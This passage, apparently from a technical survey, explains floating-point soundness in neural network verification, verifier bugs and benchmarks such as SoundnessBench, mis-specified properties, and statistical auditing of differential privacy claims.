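The standard way to handle rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic is outward rounding, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (2026), a computer-assisted proof in information theory, gives the example of 1/3, which becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. The proof uses outward rounding only to check its inequalities. The search for good values to put into them can use ordinary arithmetic, since a bad choice only weakens the bound.

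Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, tested certificates with and without outward rounding. Each certificate is meant to be an upper bound on how much an update to a deployed network can increase its loss on a batch of inputs. With outward rounding, none of 2,048 certificates fell below the exact increase. Without it, three did, by at most a millionth, so they were not upper bounds. An error that small would rarely matter, since the permitted increase was 0.05.

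Outward rounding can be slow. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, point out that the verifier PyRAT uses it on ordinary processors but not on GPUs, because PyTorch doesn't let a program choose the direction of rounding. Their own solver, JET, combines outward rounding with branch and bound on a GPU. They compared it with other verifiers on nine of the logic puzzles from VNN-COMP, with five minutes for each puzzle and all preliminary attacks switched off:

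| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| JET | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT, processor, with outward rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU, without it | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| α,β-CROWN, processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 1 |

All four wrong answers were "holds" for a property that has a counterexample. The test is small, and Tsao and Talbot call it preliminary. These puzzles are also unusually sensitive to rounding, because a solution meets the required output exactly. In the competition, where α,β-CROWN used attacks and a different solver, it answered all 100 puzzles correctly. NeuralSAT's result shows that a verifier can do well on them without guaranteed rounding, but a user can't tell from a single "holds" whether rounding affected that answer.

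Outward rounding in the verifier doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network. For that, Murray adds an allowance to the Lipschitz check. A picture passes only if

lead of the winning class > K × permitted change + D,

where K is the Lipschitz constant of the lead in exact arithmetic and D limits the effect of rounding on every permitted input. A larger K can't replace D, because rounding can make the output jump between two inputs that are almost identical. The output of h jumps from −0.25 to 1.75 at x = 0.75.

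A simple bound of this kind works for h. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error in a sum of n numbers, added in any order, is at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the total of their absolute values. For h, that is 4 × 2⁻²⁴ × 2²⁵ = 8. The upper bound rises from 1 to 9, so the network no longer gets a certificate.

Murray's check is still fast and loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's behaviour in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment recovers most of the loss. GPUPoly, a verifier that also allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks Murray tested. But Murray's theory covers only plain feed-forward networks whose activation functions, such as ReLU, add no rounding error, so it doesn't apply to transformers.

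Formal verification of the code addresses a different assumption, that the certifier is implemented correctly. The code of Tobler and colleagues' certifier is verified, but the certifier assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray's theory handles floating point, and the Rocq proof assistant has checked it, but a separate, unverified Python program issues the certificates.

Another option is to deploy a network that calculates with whole numbers. Integer addition is exact if the numbers stay within the permitted range, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. Jia and Rinard mention this approach, as do Szász and colleagues. The verifier then has to analyse the integer network itself, because a certificate for the original network doesn't apply to it.

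### Finding errors in a verifier

A programming mistake in a verifier can produce a false "holds" even when the underlying theory is correct. Jia and Rinard note that earlier researchers saw both Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally give wrong results on large benchmarks.

VNN-COMP penalises such errors, but its organisers can detect a false "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample. If every tool misses the violation, the tools that answered "holds" earn points for a wrong answer. False counterexamples are easier to catch. In 2025, some tools reported no outputs, or outputs that differed from those of the standard program onnxruntime, so Kaulen and colleagues ignored the reported outputs and ran every submitted input through onnxruntime. A counterexample accepted in this way shows that the network violates the property when run in onnxruntime.

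A benchmark with known answers can expose errors that all the tools share. Zhou and colleagues (2024) built one, SoundnessBench, by training networks to violate a property at chosen inputs while hiding those inputs from the usual attacks. A verifier that returns "holds" is therefore wrong, even if no other tool can find the violation. The benchmark revealed bugs in several leading verifiers.

Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez similarly tested their checker on 10,000 planted violations, and it rejected them all. If we treat these as independent draws, the zero-failure bound puts the chance of accepting another violation of the same kind below 0.03%, with 95% confidence. They describe such a result as evidence about the tested cases, not as a proof of soundness. Unless someone has formally verified the checker, trust in its proofs therefore depends partly on testing.

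### When the property is not what people meant

A correct certificate can also give false reassurance. If a network mislabels the original picture, a proof that the label never changes shows only that the label is always wrong. Murray therefore counts only pictures that are certified and correctly labelled.

The set of allowed inputs may also be too small. A certificate for MNIST that allows each pixel to change by 0.1 doesn't cover moving the whole digit one pixel to the left, since some pixels then change from black to white. The set may even be empty. If someone accidentally swaps the limits and requires x to be at least 1 and at most −1, there are no allowed inputs, so every property holds.

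The score can leave something out too. The car-park machine's property was that nobody pays too much, which a machine that charges nothing satisfies. In language models, an oracle that misses some toxic sentences creates the same problem. A verifier can't detect these mistakes because it receives only the written property. We can catch some of them by checking that the property rejects examples of known bad behaviour and allows at least one input, but these checks won't catch an omission nobody has thought of.

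### A privacy proof refuted by statistics

Sometimes an experiment on the finished system can show that one of the assumptions has failed, without showing which one. The clearest case comes from differential privacy, which limits how much the result of training can depend on any one example. A training method A has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if

P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S) + δ

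for every set S of possible results and all datasets D and D′ that differ in one example. With ε = 0, an example has no influence beyond the small probability δ. With ε = 0.21, it can make a result at most e^0.21 = 1.23 times as likely, again apart from δ.

For a fixed δ, the smallest ε that satisfies this condition is a worst-case quantity, because the condition covers all datasets and results. A privacy proof gives an upper bound on this ε, and an attack gives a lower bound. But training is random, so one trained model can't prove the lower bound. An auditor has to train many models and estimate probabilities, so the lower bound holds only at some confidence level.

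Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited the public code of a training method with a claimed privacy guarantee of ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵ on MNIST. They trained 100,000 models with a specially made picture in the training data and 100,000 without it. Their attack guessed from each model whether its training data had included the picture.

The attack answered "present" for 0.174% of the models trained without the picture. If the claim were true, it could do so for at most 1.23 × 0.174% + 0.001% = 0.216% of the models trained with it, apart from sampling error. The actual share was 4.922%. To allow for sampling error, we can replace the two shares by Clopper–Pearson limits with a combined error risk of 10⁻¹⁰, which are about 0.275% and 4.49%. This gives

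ε ≥ ln(4.49/0.275) = 2.79.

The audit therefore refuted the claimed ε of 0.21 with 99.99999999% confidence. This conclusion is statistical, but the remaining doubt is negligible. Even if the auditors had picked the best of a million attacks using the same models, the risk of a false refutation would be at most 1 in 10,000. The result shows that the code didn't provide the claimed privacy, but not whether the mistake was in the proof or the program. The true ε may be well above 2.79.

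An audit that finds no violation is much weaker evidence, because the attack may be poor or the sample too small. With 1,000 models of each kind, even an attack that never makes a mistake gives a lower bound on ε of only 5.6 at 95% confidence, so it couldn't refute a claim that ε is 6.

Later work has greatly reduced the computation that audits need. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), Nasr and colleagues obtained lower bounds close to the proven upper bounds from only two training runs, by observing every update during training. They also found bugs that earlier audits had missed.

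Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, audit a model by training it only once. They toss a coin for each of many examples to decide whether to include it in the training data, then guess which ones the model was trained on. If the claim is ε = 0.21 with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or about 55%. Getting 650 of 1,000 guesses right would be about six standard deviations above what the claim allows. The lower bound on ε from a single run is usually looser than one from many runs, but developers can compute it for models that are too expensive to train twice.
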